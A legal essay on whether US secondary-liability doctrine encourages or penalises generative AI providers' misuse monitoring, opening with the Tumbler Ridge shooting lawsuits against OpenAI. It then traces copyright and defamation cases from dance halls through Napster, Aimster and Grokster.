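# Whether the law gives AI developers a reason to monitor misuse, and whether monitoring is then used against them

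## The question, and the law before Napster

Misuse monitoring is the automated and human review that a generative AI provider uses to detect harmful or unlawful use of its model and act on it. Its legal significance in the United States depends largely on secondary liability, which is legal responsibility for a wrong someone else commits. Judges developed most of that doctrine in copyright cases about dance halls, department stores, a flea market and a video recorder. Its best-known application to an online service came in 2001, when a federal appeals court held that the file-sharing service Napster had to use its right to police its users to the fullest extent or be liable for their infringement. For companies that run AI models, the questions are whether the law gives them a reason to build monitoring and keep it running, and whether people who sue them can use the monitoring records to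 prove that they knew of the misuse.

One case raises both questions. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account, and human reviewers considered whether the user had broken the company's usage policy and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but made no report. In February 2026 the same user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's vice president of global policy described these events in a letter to Canada's AI minister later that month (O'Leary, 2026). According to the letter, the company had not seen "credible and imminent planning", which was its threshold for a referral. After the perpetrator's name became public, OpenAI found a second account that its system for detecting returning banned users had missed.

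On September 2, 2026, teachers, students and a principal who were at the school on the day of the Tumbler Ridge shooting sued in federal court in California. They allege that OpenAI knew of the planned attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). They also claim that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). OpenAI denies the claims. British Columbia has also sued, with a similar allegation about a rejected recommendation (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). OpenAI fought to keep the shooter's conversations confidential and lost (Global News, *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*).

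A judge in a case like this can ask the company why it did not stop the user, and how it can deny having known when its own system flagged the account. Without monitoring, OpenAI would have had no flag to explain, but also no chance to ban anyone. Much depends on what the company learned from the flag. O'Leary concedes in the letter that OpenAI knew of a policy violation, but denies that it saw an imminent plan. The plaintiffs say it knew of the plan.

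### What a monitoring system does and what it records

ChatGPT is a hosted model, which means it runs on the provider's computers. Every request therefore passes through equipment the provider controls. The companies' documents describe roughly the same sequence of steps, and each step leaves a record.

The sequence starts with an input classifier, a program that sorts requests into categories, here kinds of prohibited use. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several classifiers running at once during a conversation, each trained or prompted to detect one kind of harm. If a classifier detects what looks like an attempt to write malware, the system can add instructions to the model's prompt to steer the answer. In a narrow set of cases, it can stop the model from answering. The record at this stage is a score attached to a request, and no employee has read anything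 yet.

An output filter checks the model's answer in the same way. Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring*, which covers the OpenAI models offered through its Azure cloud, describes classifiers that examine both prompts and completions and assign severity levels to what they detect. If the filter runs before the answer reaches the user, the provider can withhold the answer. A log of withheld answers helps the provider show that it took care, but it also helps a plaintiff show that the provider could recognise and stop a bad answer.

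A serious enough score, or a pattern of less serious ones, flags the conversation or the account. Single messages are often ambiguous, and an automated influence operation, for example, may look harmless one message at a time. Anthropic therefore also summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries for concerns about the account as a whole. Such a summary is probably more useful to a plaintiff than a score, because it describes in ordinary language what a user seems to be doing.

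Human reviewers then read the flagged material. At OpenAI, trained staff assess a flagged conversation in context and either dismiss it, send it for more detailed review or find a violation, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Cases with signs of serious real-world harm get a deeper investigation with structured criteria, and the company notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. The file can now contain an employee's judgment and perhaps the reasons for it, so a company will struggle to deny that it was aware of what its reviewer wrote up.

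If the reviewers find a bannable offence, OpenAI disables the account. It may also ban the same person's other accounts and try to block new ones. Users can appeal, and staff then review the decision. So a ban can leave OpenAI with a dated finding that a user broke a particular rule, the user's appeal, and the staff's review.

How long the log is kept depends on the product. For requests sent through OpenAI's programming interface, OpenAI's *Your data* gives a default of up to 30 days for abuse monitoring logs, which may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. The logs are kept longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people. Approved customers can have their content left out of the logs, but OpenAI still keeps for manual review any image that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material.

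For consumer accounts, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* sets much longer retention periods once an automated system has flagged a chat as a violation. Anthropic may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. Unless a dispute or another exception keeps the chat in storage, Anthropic could therefore hold the score for five years after deleting the conversation. A court would then have evidence that the chat was flagged, but little evidence of why.

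The developer of an open-weight model gets none of these records, because anyone can download the files and run them without sending requests to the developer's computers. The developer can train the model to refuse certain requests and ship a filter with it, but whoever runs the files can remove the filter. If another company hosts the model for its own customers, that company can keep its own records. Anderson, in a law-journal note on AI platforms and secondary copyright liability, contrasts closely monitored proprietary models with open ones, whose developers may be able to say that they have no ongoing relationship with users and cannot supervise them.

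### Liability for what someone else does

A person who copies a protected work without permission infringes directly. Anderson thinks it unlikely that AI developers are direct infringers when users prompt a model into copying, because the developers lack the required volition, roughly a deliberate act of copying. That view can be disputed, but it explains why the developer's liability depends so much on the user's infringement and the developer's connection to it.

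The Copyright Act expressly makes only direct infringers liable. Judges extended liability to others through the doctrines of contributory and vicarious infringement. Contributory infringement is liability for helping or encouraging another person's infringement. The classic definition comes from *Gershwin Publishing v. Columbia Artists Management*, a 1971 decision of the federal appeals court in New York, and covered anyone who, with knowledge of the infringing activity, "induces, causes or materially contributes to" it. Since the Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Cox v. Sony*, contributory infringement has required intent. A defendant is liable for vicarious infringement if it had the right and ability to supervise the infringer and a direct financial interest in the infringement, whether or not it knew about the infringement.

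What a provider finds by monitoring is therefore evidence of knowledge, which matters for contributory infringement, while its ability to monitor and block is evidence of control, which matters for vicarious infringement. Anderson points out that the separation is not perfect, because a provider's ignorance of what its users do might support its claim that it had no real ability to supervise them.

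The law recognizes several kinds of knowledge. Actual knowledge is awareness of particular wrongful acts or material, such as a reviewer has after reading a conversation. Constructive knowledge is knowledge the law attributes to someone who had reason to know, whether or not they did. A company might have constructive knowledge of misuse that was flagged but never reviewed. Willful blindness means deliberately avoiding confirmation of a fact one believes is probably true, and courts often treat it as knowledge. A company that turned off a classifier because it disliked what it kept finding would risk being accused of this. These AI examples are only illustrations, and a judge could classify them differently.

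Under the vicarious rule, a service is liable for its users' infringement if it has control over the infringers and a direct financial interest in what they do, unless it has used its power to stop the infringement. Lawyers often call this a "duty to police", but failing to monitor users is not itself a violation. The strength of the incentive to monitor therefore depends on how likely a plaintiff is to prove infringement, control and financial interest. A developer that has given up control of its model has little reason to fear this particular rule.

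### Dance halls, landlords and a swap meet

The vicarious liability rule grew out of an employer's responsibility for its employees. Judges extended it by comparing defendants to dance hall owners and landlords.

In *Dreamland Ball Room v. Shapiro, Bernstein & Co.* (1929), the owners of a hall charged the public for entry and hired an orchestra leader to supply the music, but had no say in the choice of musicians or tunes. The orchestra played copyrighted songs without permission, and a federal appeals court held the owners liable (*Agency-Liability for Infringement of Copyright by Independent Contractor*, a contemporary case note). In the landlord cases, by contrast, a landlord who did not know of a tenant's infringement and exercised no control over the leased premises was not liable for the tenant's sales.

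The New York appeals court had to choose between these models in *Shapiro, Bernstein & Co. v. H.L. Green Co.* (1963). Green ran a chain of department stores where a concessionaire sold bootleg records. Under their contract, the concessionaire's employees had to obey Green's regulations, Green could dismiss them at its discretion, and Green took 10 or 12 percent of the gross receipts. Green played no active part in the record business and did not know of the infringement. The court still thought Green closer to the dance-hall owner and held it liable, because it made money from the sales and the contract gave it the power to stop them, even though it had never used that power.

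In *Fonovisa Inc. v. Cherry Auction Inc*, Judge Schroeder (1996) applied this reasoning to a flea market, writing for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California and later decided *Napster*. Cherry Auction ran the market in Fresno, where vendors rented booths by the day. In 1991 the county sheriff's department raided it and seized more than 38,000 counterfeit recordings. A year later the sheriff found vendors still selling counterfeits and wrote to the operators, reminding them that they had agreed to provide identifying information about each vendor. Fonovisa, a company that owned rights in Latin music, sent its own investigator in 1993 and then sued.

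The trial judge dismissed the case, reasoning that Cherry Auction was like an absentee landlord. Schroeder and the other appeals judges disagreed. According to the complaint, Cherry Auction "controlled and patrolled" the premises, could expel any vendor for any reason, promoted the market and decided which customers came in. The judges held that this was enough control. Cherry Auction argued that it took no commission on the records and collected only a low daily rent, but the court counted the admission fees, parking and food sales from customers looking for cheap counterfeits, because the pirated records were a "draw", as the music had been in the dance halls.

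The contributory claim also survived. For purposes of the appeal, nobody disputed that the operators knew what the vendors were selling. Schroeder found that the operators materially contributed to the infringement by providing ordinary market services such as space, utilities, parking, advertising and plumbing. On a related trademark claim, she approved an earlier ruling that a flea market "willfully blind" to its vendors' violations could be liable without proof of actual knowledge.

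*Fonovisa* was an appeal from a dismissal, so the judges took the complaint as true and decided only that the suit could go ahead. Schroeder cited with approval a trade-show case, *Polygram v. Nevada/TIG*, in which the organiser's policing of its booths was one of the facts that established control. A venue's patrols could therefore help satisfy an element of the claim against it. Not patrolling would not reliably have helped either, since the unused contractual power in *Green* had satisfied the same element. By 1996 a venue was safest if it had no control, and next safest if it had control and used it well.

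### The video recorder after the sale

Twelve years before *Fonovisa*, in *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.*, the Supreme Court considered a defendant that had no control over how customers used its product. Film studios had sued Sony because owners of its home video recorders taped television programmes. Justice Stevens wrote for a five-to-four majority that Sony was not liable.

Two parts of the reasoning bear on AI. First, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's summary of the ruling, Sony's only contact with users came "at the moment of sale", whereas defendants in earlier cases had been in a position to control the infringing use. Second, the studios argued that Sony had sold the machines with constructive knowledge that some buyers would make unauthorised copies, but the majority found no precedent for liability on that theory. Borrowing from patent law, it held that selling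 copying equipment is not contributory infringement if the product is merely "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Without this rule, copyright owners could have blocked the sale of a machine that many people used lawfully.

Unlike a hosted model, a downloadable model resembles the video recorder in the first respect. The operator of a hosted model handles each user request and can refuse it. Anderson concludes that *Sony* may shield model developers only if they lack an ongoing relationship with their users and do nothing else that indicates an intent to induce infringement. He adds that developers also deliver improvements through an ongoing relationship, so a rule that rewards ending the relationship may discourage the arrangement under which safeguards are easiest to maintain.

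Goodyear (2025), in *Infringing Information Architectures*, reads the history since the 1970s as a gradual turn toward intent. He defines intent as a provider's action or inaction once it is aware of a particular alleged infringement, when that conduct is substantially certain to further the infringement. If he is right, flagging a particular user matters much more than general awareness that people misuse a system, because the provider's next decision can then be judged.

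### Prodigy's moderators and the response of Congress

Defamation law produced the clearest example of a company that suffered for moderating. Under that law, publishers such as newspapers are responsible for what they print, while distributors such as bookshops and newsstands are generally liable only if they knew or had reason to know of the defamatory material.

In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court treated CompuServe, an online service, as a distributor. CompuServe carried an electronic newsletter that another firm managed, and had no opportunity to review the text before it went online. According to the Digital Media Law Project, the court compared the service to a library or newsstand and thought CompuServe could no more feasibly examine every publication it carried than any other distributor could.

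Prodigy, a competitor, had advertised itself as a family-oriented service that exercised editorial control. Its software screened every bulletin-board post for offensive language. It published content guidelines and contracted with "Board Leaders" to enforce them by deleting posts and sending each author a prepared explanation. In 1994 someone used its financial board, "Money Talk", to accuse the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of criminal fraud, and the brokerage sued Prodigy.

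Justice Ain (1995), in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, ruled that Prodigy was a publisher. The company argued that its users posted 60,000 messages a day, too many to review by hand. Ain replied that Prodigy's own "policies, technology and staffing decisions" had made it a publisher, and that its "conscious choice" to gain the benefits of editorial control had exposed it to greater liability than CompuServe. Samson notes in a digest of the case that the ruling applied even though Prodigy's control was far from comprehensive. The screening software could count against Prodigy without catching the offending posts or even looking for libel.

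Ain anticipated the objection that other services would respond by giving up moderation. He answered that this wrongly assumed the market would refuse to pay a service for its greater control and the legal risk that came with it. His answer is partly plausible, since Prodigy did use its clean boards to attract families. But it requires subscribers to value moderation enough to cover libel judgments over whatever the moderators miss, and a service can avoid that risk by not moderating. The decision also had limited authority, because New York's "Supreme Court", where Ain sat, is a trial court, and the brokerage dropped the suit after Prodigy apologised.

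Congress acted before other courts could make much use of the ruling. It enacted section 230 of the Communications Act on February 8, 1996, two weeks after the decision in *Fonovisa*. The section, titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* in the U.S. Code, includes among its policies to "remove disincentives" for developing and using blocking and filtering technologies. Under section 230(c)(1), no provider or user of an interactive computer service is treated as the publisher or speaker of information from another information content provider. Section 230(c)(2) protects a provider from civil liability for voluntarily acting in good faith to restrict material it considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing or otherwise objectionable, and for giving others the technical means to do so. Prodigy's screening would no longer have made it liable as a publisher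 for the posts that got through.

The protection did not cover copyright. Section 230(e)(2) leaves intellectual property law unchanged, so the dance-hall line of cases and *Fonovisa* continued to apply online. In 1998 Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which added Section 512 to the copyright statute. Section 512 created safe harbors, which protect services from liability if they meet stated conditions. To qualify, a service that stores users' material must, among other things, remove it once the service has actual knowledge that the material infringes. The same applies when the service becomes aware of facts that make infringement apparent, which lawyers call "red flag" knowledge, as the Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* explains.

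Under section 512(m), safe harbor does not depend on "a service provider monitoring its service or affirmatively seeking facts indicating infringing activity", as quoted in S.D.N.Y.'s *Viacom International, Inc. et al v. Youtube, Inc. et al* (2010), a federal trial court decision from New York. The one exception concerns standard technical measures, meaning agreed industry tools for identifying or protecting copyrighted works. The provision's heading is "Protection of privacy". At a 2016 roundtable recorded in *Applicable Legal Standards* (2016), Kerry Sheehan of the advocacy group Public Knowledge said Congress explicitly chose to reject a duty to monitor because surveillance would inhibit people from speaking openly with one another. Another participant suggested that red-flag knowledge concerns facts that have become known to a service, whether or not it looked for them.

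Congress wrote both statutes long before generative models existed, and whether they cover such models is a separate dispute. They treated monitoring differently for the services they did cover. Section 230 protects a service that filters, while Section 512(m) protects one that doesn't monitor but has no clause that keeps the results of voluntary monitoring from counting as knowledge. A service that searched its own files and found an infringing song therefore had to remove it or risk losing the safe harbor. A service that had never searched could keep the song and the protection until it received a copyright owner's notice or encountered some other red flag.

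## The Napster rulings of 2001 and 2002

Napster began service in June 1999, the year after Congress passed the DMCA. Eighteen record companies sued it that December, and a group of songwriters and music publishers sued in January. Neither case reached trial. An injunction pushed Napster to settle for about $26 million and then into bankruptcy, according to the University of Oregon's *Contributory and Vicarious Liability for Peer-to-Peer File Sharing Services*. The rulings on Napster's liability therefore all come from a dispute over a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains a defendant until trial. At that stage the plaintiffs only had to show that they would probably win.

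Marilyn Hall Patel, a federal trial judge in San Francisco, granted the injunction in July 2000. The Ninth Circuit sent it back to her to narrow in February 2001. In March 2002 the appeals court upheld the narrower version and an order that kept Napster's file transfers switched off.

### What Napster could see

Napster kept no music on its own computers. A user installed the company's free program, MusicShare, chose a user name and password, and put MP3 files in a folder on the hard drive. When the user logged on, the program checked that the files were in MP3 format and sent their names to Napster's servers, which added them to an index of the files available from users who were online. To find a song, another user typed an artist or title, and the server searched the file names for those words. The server then sent the internet address of the computer that held the file, and the two users'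 computers transferred it directly. The Ninth Circuit's *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc* (2001) describes this design at length because both of its main holdings depend on it.

Napster had the names of files but not the recordings, and users chose the file names, sometimes misspelling them. The company did not necessarily know who its users were either. Patel (2000), in *A & M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.*, found that registration required no real name or address. But Napster could close any account, and its website reserved the right to do so "for any reason in Napster's sole discretion".

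Patel had little doubt that people used Napster mostly to share copyrighted files. Users shared about 10,000 files a second, and copyright holders owned or administered 87 percent of the files in a sample of 1,150. Napster had no revenue yet, but its internal documents described plans to make money from its users.

Patel relied on two pieces of evidence that directly concern monitoring. Napster had told her about its improved methods of blocking users when rights holders complained. She called this "tantamount to an admission that defendant can, and sometimes does, police its service", which helped the plaintiffs prove control. She also cited a document in which Sean Parker, a co-founder, mentioned the need to remain ignorant of users' real names and internet addresses "since they are exchanging pirated music", and treated it as evidence of actual knowledge.

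Patel's injunction forbade Napster to help anyone copy the plaintiffs' music without permission and gave the company "the burden of developing a means to comply". The Ninth Circuit suspended the injunction two days later, on her deadline for compliance.

### Knowledge of particular files

On appeal Napster relied on *Sony*, the video recorder case. Judge Patel had thought Napster's lawful uses too small to matter. The Ninth Circuit disagreed on this point, because under *Sony* the test is what a product can be used for, and she had looked only at how people were using Napster at the time. The judges said they would not "impute the requisite level of knowledge" to Napster merely because people can use file-sharing technology to infringe copyright.

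Napster still lost the argument. The judges drew "a clear distinction between the architecture of the Napster system and Napster's conduct". They were separating the system's design, with its central index and direct transfers, from what the company does with the system's capacities while running it. An operator contributes to infringement if it "learns of specific infringing material available on his system" and fails to remove it. Without specific information about infringement, it is not liable merely because the structure of its system allows infringement.

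The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the record companies' trade body, had told Napster about more than 12,000 infringing files. Napster said it had terminated the users who offered them, but the songs were still available on the service. The judges concluded that Napster knew of particular infringing material, could have blocked the people supplying it, and had failed to remove it. They followed *Fonovisa* on the other element, material contribution, reasoning that Napster provided the "site and facilities" for infringement, as the flea market had. Judge Schroeder, who wrote *Fonovisa*, was on the panel.

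The opinion is less clear about how sure the operator has to be. In the part on the injunction, the judges limited contributory liability to cases where Napster receives "reasonable knowledge" of specific infringing files, "knows or should know" that they are available on the system, and fails to act. "Should know" sounds like constructive knowledge. Yet in the next sentence they wrote that the mere existence of the system is not enough without "actual notice" and a failure to remove the material. Plaintiffs and defendants could each cite one of these sentences for support, but the two are consistent if the knowledge must concern particular files and need not be certain, which is probably what the judges meant.

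Napster also claimed protection under the DMCA's safe harbors. Patel had rejected the claim in a footnote, reasoning that a service with constructive knowledge of infringement could not qualify. The appeals judges did not accept this reasoning and left the matter for trial, including whether copyright owners must give "official" notice before a service counts as knowing about infringement.

### The right to police, and its limits

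*Sony* was no defense to the vicarious claim, because vicarious infringement had not been at issue before the Supreme Court in that case. The plaintiffs easily showed a financial interest, even though Napster had no revenue, because free music drew users and Napster's future income depended on having more of them.

On supervision, the judges first noted that Napster had reserved the right to close accounts. They then stated what has become known as the policing rule, which is that to escape vicarious liability, "the reserved right to police must be exercised to its fullest extent". A service that turns "a blind eye to detectable acts of infringement" for the sake of profit is liable.

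The judges agreed only "in part" with Patel's finding on supervision. They wrote that she had failed to see that the "premises" Napster controlled had boundaries. Napster's right and ability to police was "cabined by the system's current architecture", and the system did not read the contents of files except to check their format. Without this limit, Napster might have been liable for every infringing song that passed between its users.

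Napster could, however, search its index of file names and shut out the users whose files appeared in it, so the index was part of the premises. The judges recognised that a misspelled name might not match a copyrighted title, but reasoned that names had to correspond "reasonably or roughly" to the music for anyone to find anything on Napster. The company, its users and the record companies had equal access to the infringing files through the same search function, so an ordinary user's search was a fair indication of what Napster itself could detect.

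### Why "duty to police" can mislead

Both holdings refer to the system's "architecture", but for different purposes. In the contributory holding, it stops a plaintiff from proving knowledge by pointing to the system's design, while in the vicarious holding it limits how far the operator has to look for infringement. Neither doctrine contains the combined rule that a service must search as far as its system allows, but only after it learns of infringement.

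A service that has never received a complaint or searched its own index has no specific knowledge of infringement, so the contributory claim fails. It may still be vicariously liable if infringing files attract its customers and it can remove the people who supply them, because vicarious liability does not require knowledge. A service that gets no financial benefit from infringement is not vicariously liable, however little it polices its system, but the contributory claim is strong if it ignores a notice about a particular file.

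The phrase "duty to police" has a source in the 2002 opinion, reproduced in FindLaw's *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc*, where the judges wrote that Napster "has a duty to police its system in order to avoid vicarious infringement". Without the last six words, the phrase reads like a free-standing obligation to monitor. Napster did have such an obligation by then, but only because Patel had ordered it to search.

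The Ninth Circuit is partly to blame for the confusion, because it combined the doctrines when it told Patel how to rewrite her injunction. It found the original overbroad for placing the entire burden of preventing infringement on Napster. Under the new version, the plaintiffs would have to give notice of their works, and of files containing them, before Napster had to disable access, and Napster would have to police its service "within the limits of the system". The judges did not explain why the policing should wait for a notice if vicarious liability does not depend on knowledge. Patel had mentioned a practical reason in another context. MP3 files carried no copyright notice and different artists used the same song titles, so Napster could search only for works that it knew somebody had claimed.

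### Notice, search and block

Patel issued the new injunction on March 5, 2001, with a similar order in each pending lawsuit. The order in the suits by the band Metallica and the rapper Dr. Dre is *Metallica v. Napster, Inc* (2001), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. For each work, the plaintiffs had to supply the title, the composer or featured artist, the name of at least one file on Napster that contained it, and a certification that they owned or controlled the rights. Napster then had three business days to block the files from its index. When users logged on, it also had to check the names of all their files and block any works the plaintiffs had listed. Both sides had to take reasonable measures to find variations in spelling.

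Patel saw a problem with relying on notices alone, because a file was available only while its owner was online, and the next user might give the same song another name. She wrote that an order that depended on the plaintiffs identifying each infringing file would be "illusory". She thought it might be easier for Napster to search its index for the works on the plaintiffs' lists, and she ruled that the results would give Napster "reasonable knowledge of specific infringing files".

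That ruling made Napster's monitoring a source of liability as well as a defense. Napster had to search to satisfy the policing rule, and whatever it found then counted as the knowledge needed for contributory infringement, so it could not leave up a song it had found. Patel was ruling only on searches under her order, using lists that the copyright owners had supplied. But the Ninth Circuit had written about an operator that "learns of" specific material without specifying how it must learn, so a voluntary search would seem to qualify too.

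Napster had started work on a filter soon after the February decision. In Napster's first compliance report (2001), dated March 12, its lawyers described two stages of screening. One compared the names of incoming files with about 26,000 pairs of artists and titles, and the other with some 6 million file names already reported or collected. Napster had also arranged to license a database of variant spellings, including 50 for the band 'N Sync, and had found a way to block files whose names users had disguised with a pig Latin program.

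The report is a party's account of its own efforts, but its examples of overblocking are plausible. Metallica wanted its studio recordings blocked but allowed the sharing of live ones. The filter would remove both, along with Pat Boone's cover of "Enter Sandman". One publisher claimed a single arrangement of "Ave Maria", and blocking by title alone would have excluded more than 200 others. Napster complained that the plaintiffs were sending hundreds of thousands of titles without any file names, contrary to the order.

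According to Napster's third report (2001), the company had excluded roughly 87,000 more artist and title pairs by early April. The same report quotes the plaintiffs' charge that Napster "contemptuously refuses to employ an effective filter". At a hearing on April 10, Patel called the situation "disgraceful", according to HITS Daily Double, a music trade publication. She said that if people could find a song on the service, Napster ought to be able to block it, and if it could not, "maybe the system needs to be closed down".

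### The filter that was more than 99 percent effective

On June 27 Napster moved to a filter based on audio fingerprinting, which identifies a recording by its sound, whatever the user has named the file. The first tests showed that some of the listed works were still getting through. Napster suspended file transfers on July 1 to fix the problem, and on July 11 it told Patel that it was ready to resume. She ordered it to keep transfers off until it satisfied her that the filter worked, and said the standard was "to get it down to zero".

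In a statement that day, Napster (2001) said the filter was effective for over 99 percent of the works in the plaintiffs' notices. Harris (2001), in *Judge orders Napster off-line*, reported for the Associated Press that the company's lawyers had given Patel a similar figure. Stereophile's *Last Gasp for Napster?* gives two more precise figures, a blocking rate of 99.4 percent and an error rate of 0.02 percent. Napster's lawyer Steven Cohen based the error rate on 174 copyrighted titles among 950,000 files, and said that music industry monitors had verified it.

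Cohen's arithmetic is right, since 174 divided by 950,000 is about 0.018 percent. The 99.4 percent seems to be the share of forbidden material that the filter caught, whereas the 0.02 percent is the share of files on the system that should not have been there. Both figures came from Napster's side. The Ninth Circuit gave no percentage in its 2002 opinion. It said only that the filter had not stopped infringement of all the listed works and that Patel had found more could be done.

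Even a very low error rate could leave a lot of copying. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Russell Frackman, argued that one unauthorised song could reach millions of people. At the 10,000 files a second that Patel recorded in 2000, an error rate of 0.02 percent would mean about two infringing transfers a second, if users requested those files as often as others. A company that measures its filter and reports 99 percent success also gives its opponent a measurement of the failures. Allen Baden, a copyright lawyer quoted by Harris, called Napster's figure a "sort of damning admission that they don't have it yet".

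A week later the Ninth Circuit temporarily stayed the shutdown order while the appeal went ahead, though Pollstar's *Napster Can Go Back Online* described the order as overturned. On March 25, 2002, the court upheld both the March 2001 injunction and the shutdown order. It rejected the plaintiffs' argument that Napster should have to block all their works, including those for which they had supplied no file names. It also rejected Napster's objection to the "zero tolerance" standard, because the standard applied only to works listed in proper notices. Napster had to do "everything feasible" to block those works.

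### Using tools or building better ones

The policing rule could require a service only to use the detection tools it already has, or it could also require it to develop better ones. The difference matters to a company deciding whether to invest in monitoring, because if the rule covers only existing tools, a company that builds few of them will have little policing to do.

The wording of the 2001 opinion favours the narrower reading. The Ninth Circuit referred to the system's "current" architecture and told Patel to bear in mind that Napster did not "currently appear" to have access to users' MP3 files. In March 2001, Patel ordered Napster to block certain recordings even before their release, reasoning partly that Napster could store information about a work and screen for it "even without enhancing its technology".

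But the distinction between using existing tools and building new ones was unclear from the start. In February 2001 Napster had an index, a search function and the power to close accounts. Its lawyers said the company then had to create a filter that checked file names at log-in, which was "extraordinarily difficult to develop". The Ninth Circuit upheld the injunction that made this work necessary, so Napster had to do more than use the software it already had.

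Napster argued that using a new kind of filter, the audio filter, went beyond its duty, quoting the judges' own phrase "cabined by the system's current architecture". The judges were "not persuaded", reasoning in the opinion on FindLaw that the new filter was no departure from Napster's reserved ability to police, because Napster would still be searching files on its index. On this view, a service's architecture determines where it has to look, but the service may have to use better tools to look there.

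The weak point in this reasoning is that the judges did not explain how an audio fingerprinting filter fitted within their 2001 limit. They had limited the premises Napster had to police partly because its system did not read the contents of files, and such a filter analyses those contents. One possible answer is that the architecture had changed, since Napster had installed the filter two weeks before the shutdown order. But Napster said it had done so "at the direction of the Court" and on a court-ordered deadline. If a judge can order a new tool and then count it as part of the current system, the limit gives a defendant little protection.

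The judges' second reason was narrower. A trial court can modify an injunction when the facts change, and the file-name filter had proved easy to evade, so Patel could require a filter that might work better. That reason concerns a judge's power over a company already under an order that it has not fully complied with. The Ninth Circuit reviewed the underlying law afresh but would overturn such an order's terms only for an abuse of discretion.

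A judge who issues an injunction can give the defendant time to build a better filter and keep the service offline until it works. Damages, by contrast, depend on what the defendant had the right and ability to do when the infringement took place. The Ninth Circuit never decided whether Napster owed money for infringement that a better filter would have prevented, so the 2002 decision is weak authority for saying that a service must pay because it failed to invent one.

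The 2002 opinion still has some authority. In the passage on the new filter, the judges repeated that Napster had to use its right to police to the fullest extent to avoid vicarious liability, and they did not limit that point to contempt or compliance. A plaintiff seeking damages could cite the passage against a service that knew of a better filter and chose not to install it. The service could reply that the 2001 opinion limits its duty to the system as it stood, and that the judges did not require Napster to route the music through its own servers in either appeal.

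## How courts treated monitoring, filtering and deliberate ignorance, 2003 to 2025

The *Napster* judges had limited the company's duty to what its system allowed it to see and block. This gave anyone starting a similar service after 2001 a reason to build one whose operator could see and block less. Several companies did so, with mixed results in court. Much depended on why a company had chosen its design, and some had put their reasons in writing.

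### Aimster's encryption

John Deep's Aimster let people swap files while connected through an instant-messaging service such as AOL's. When a user typed in a song's name, Aimster's server searched the shared folders of users who were online and instructed a computer that had the file to send it, much as Napster did. But Aimster's free software also encrypted what users sent one another, and Deep said he therefore could not know which songs they were copying.

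The record companies won a preliminary injunction that shut Aimster down, and Deep appealed. He argued that under *Sony* constructive knowledge of infringement was not enough for contributory liability, and that the encryption had kept him from having actual knowledge. Judge Posner (2003), in *In re Aimster Copyright Litigation*, rejected the argument for the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago. "Willful blindness is knowledge, in copyright law," he wrote, as it is in the law generally. He compared Deep to a drug trafficker who sometimes pretended to fuss under the hood of his car during a delivery so that he could deny knowing about it.

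Posner thought the privacy that encryption provides had social benefits as well as costs, and he said that a company selling encrypted messaging does not become a contributory infringer merely because some customers use it to infringe. But he held that a company that would otherwise be liable cannot gain immunity by using encryption to avoid knowing what its users do. The other evidence against Deep was strong. Aimster's tutorial used only copyrighted music as examples of what to share, including songs that the record companies had already complained about. For $4.95 a month, members of "Club Aimster" could download any of the 40 most popular songs with one click. Deep produced no evidence that anyone had ever used the service lawfully. He complained that encryption made such evidence hard to find, which Posner called a "self-inflicted wound".

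He also said that if a file-sharing service has substantial infringing uses as well as lawful ones, its provider must show that eliminating or greatly reducing the infringement would have been disproportionately costly. Aimster failed this test too, because it had not shown that encryption "effective against the service provider itself" added important value or saved significant cost. A business messaging company could probably pass, since its customers may well pay for messages that nobody else, including the company, can read.

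The record companies wanted a stricter rule, under which a service would be liable whenever it knew that people were using it to infringe. They argued that a service, unlike the seller of a video recorder, has a continuing relationship with its customers and can monitor them and close their accounts. Posner agreed that the ability to prevent infringement matters, but he did not think it always decides the case. He reasoned that such a rule could shut down a useful service, such as AOL's instant messaging, where detecting infringement is highly burdensome. He also thought the Ninth Circuit was wrong to suggest in *Napster* that actual knowledge of specific infringing uses is enough for contributory liability.

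Posner was less sure about vicarious liability. Aimster could have limited infringement by dropping the encryption and monitoring its system. But Sony could also have done so by redesigning its recorder, and the Supreme Court had not held Sony liable. Posner left the question open and counted Aimster's "ostrich-like refusal" to find out about infringement as further evidence of contributory infringement.

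The encryption also hurt Aimster's defense under the DMCA. The safe harbors require a service to do what it reasonably can about repeat infringers, and Posner found that Aimster had made itself unable to do anything by teaching users to encrypt their transfers.

### Software without a server

Grokster and StreamCast gave away software that connected users' computers directly, without a central server. On the network that Grokster used, some users' computers acted as "supernodes", which kept temporary indexes of the files on computers connected to them. In some versions of the network behind StreamCast's program, Morpheus, each computer passed searches along to others. Neither company had a central point from which to watch searches or transfers, so neither knew which files people were copying or when.

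Film studios, record companies and music publishers sued the companies that distributed the software. They had notified those companies of 8 million copyrighted files that people could obtain with it, compared with 12,000 in the *Napster* notices. The Ninth Circuit still upheld the trial judge's ruling that the software companies were neither contributorily nor vicariously liable (Thomas, 2004, *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios, Inc. v. Grokster Ltd*). According to Samson's summary of the decision, the companies did not know of the infringements at a time when they were contributing to them or could have prevented them. By the time a notice arrived, the user already had the software, and the company had no index from which to remove the files.

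The vicarious claim failed because Grokster and StreamCast had neither an agreed right nor a current ability to supervise users. The judges added that the companies had no independent duty to police infringement. On this reasoning, leaving out the controls fully protected the companies from vicarious liability. But the ruling covered only the current versions of the software. There was some evidence that both companies had earlier run their own supernodes, so the judges did not decide whether a company that gave up its index would still be liable for infringement that happened while it had one.

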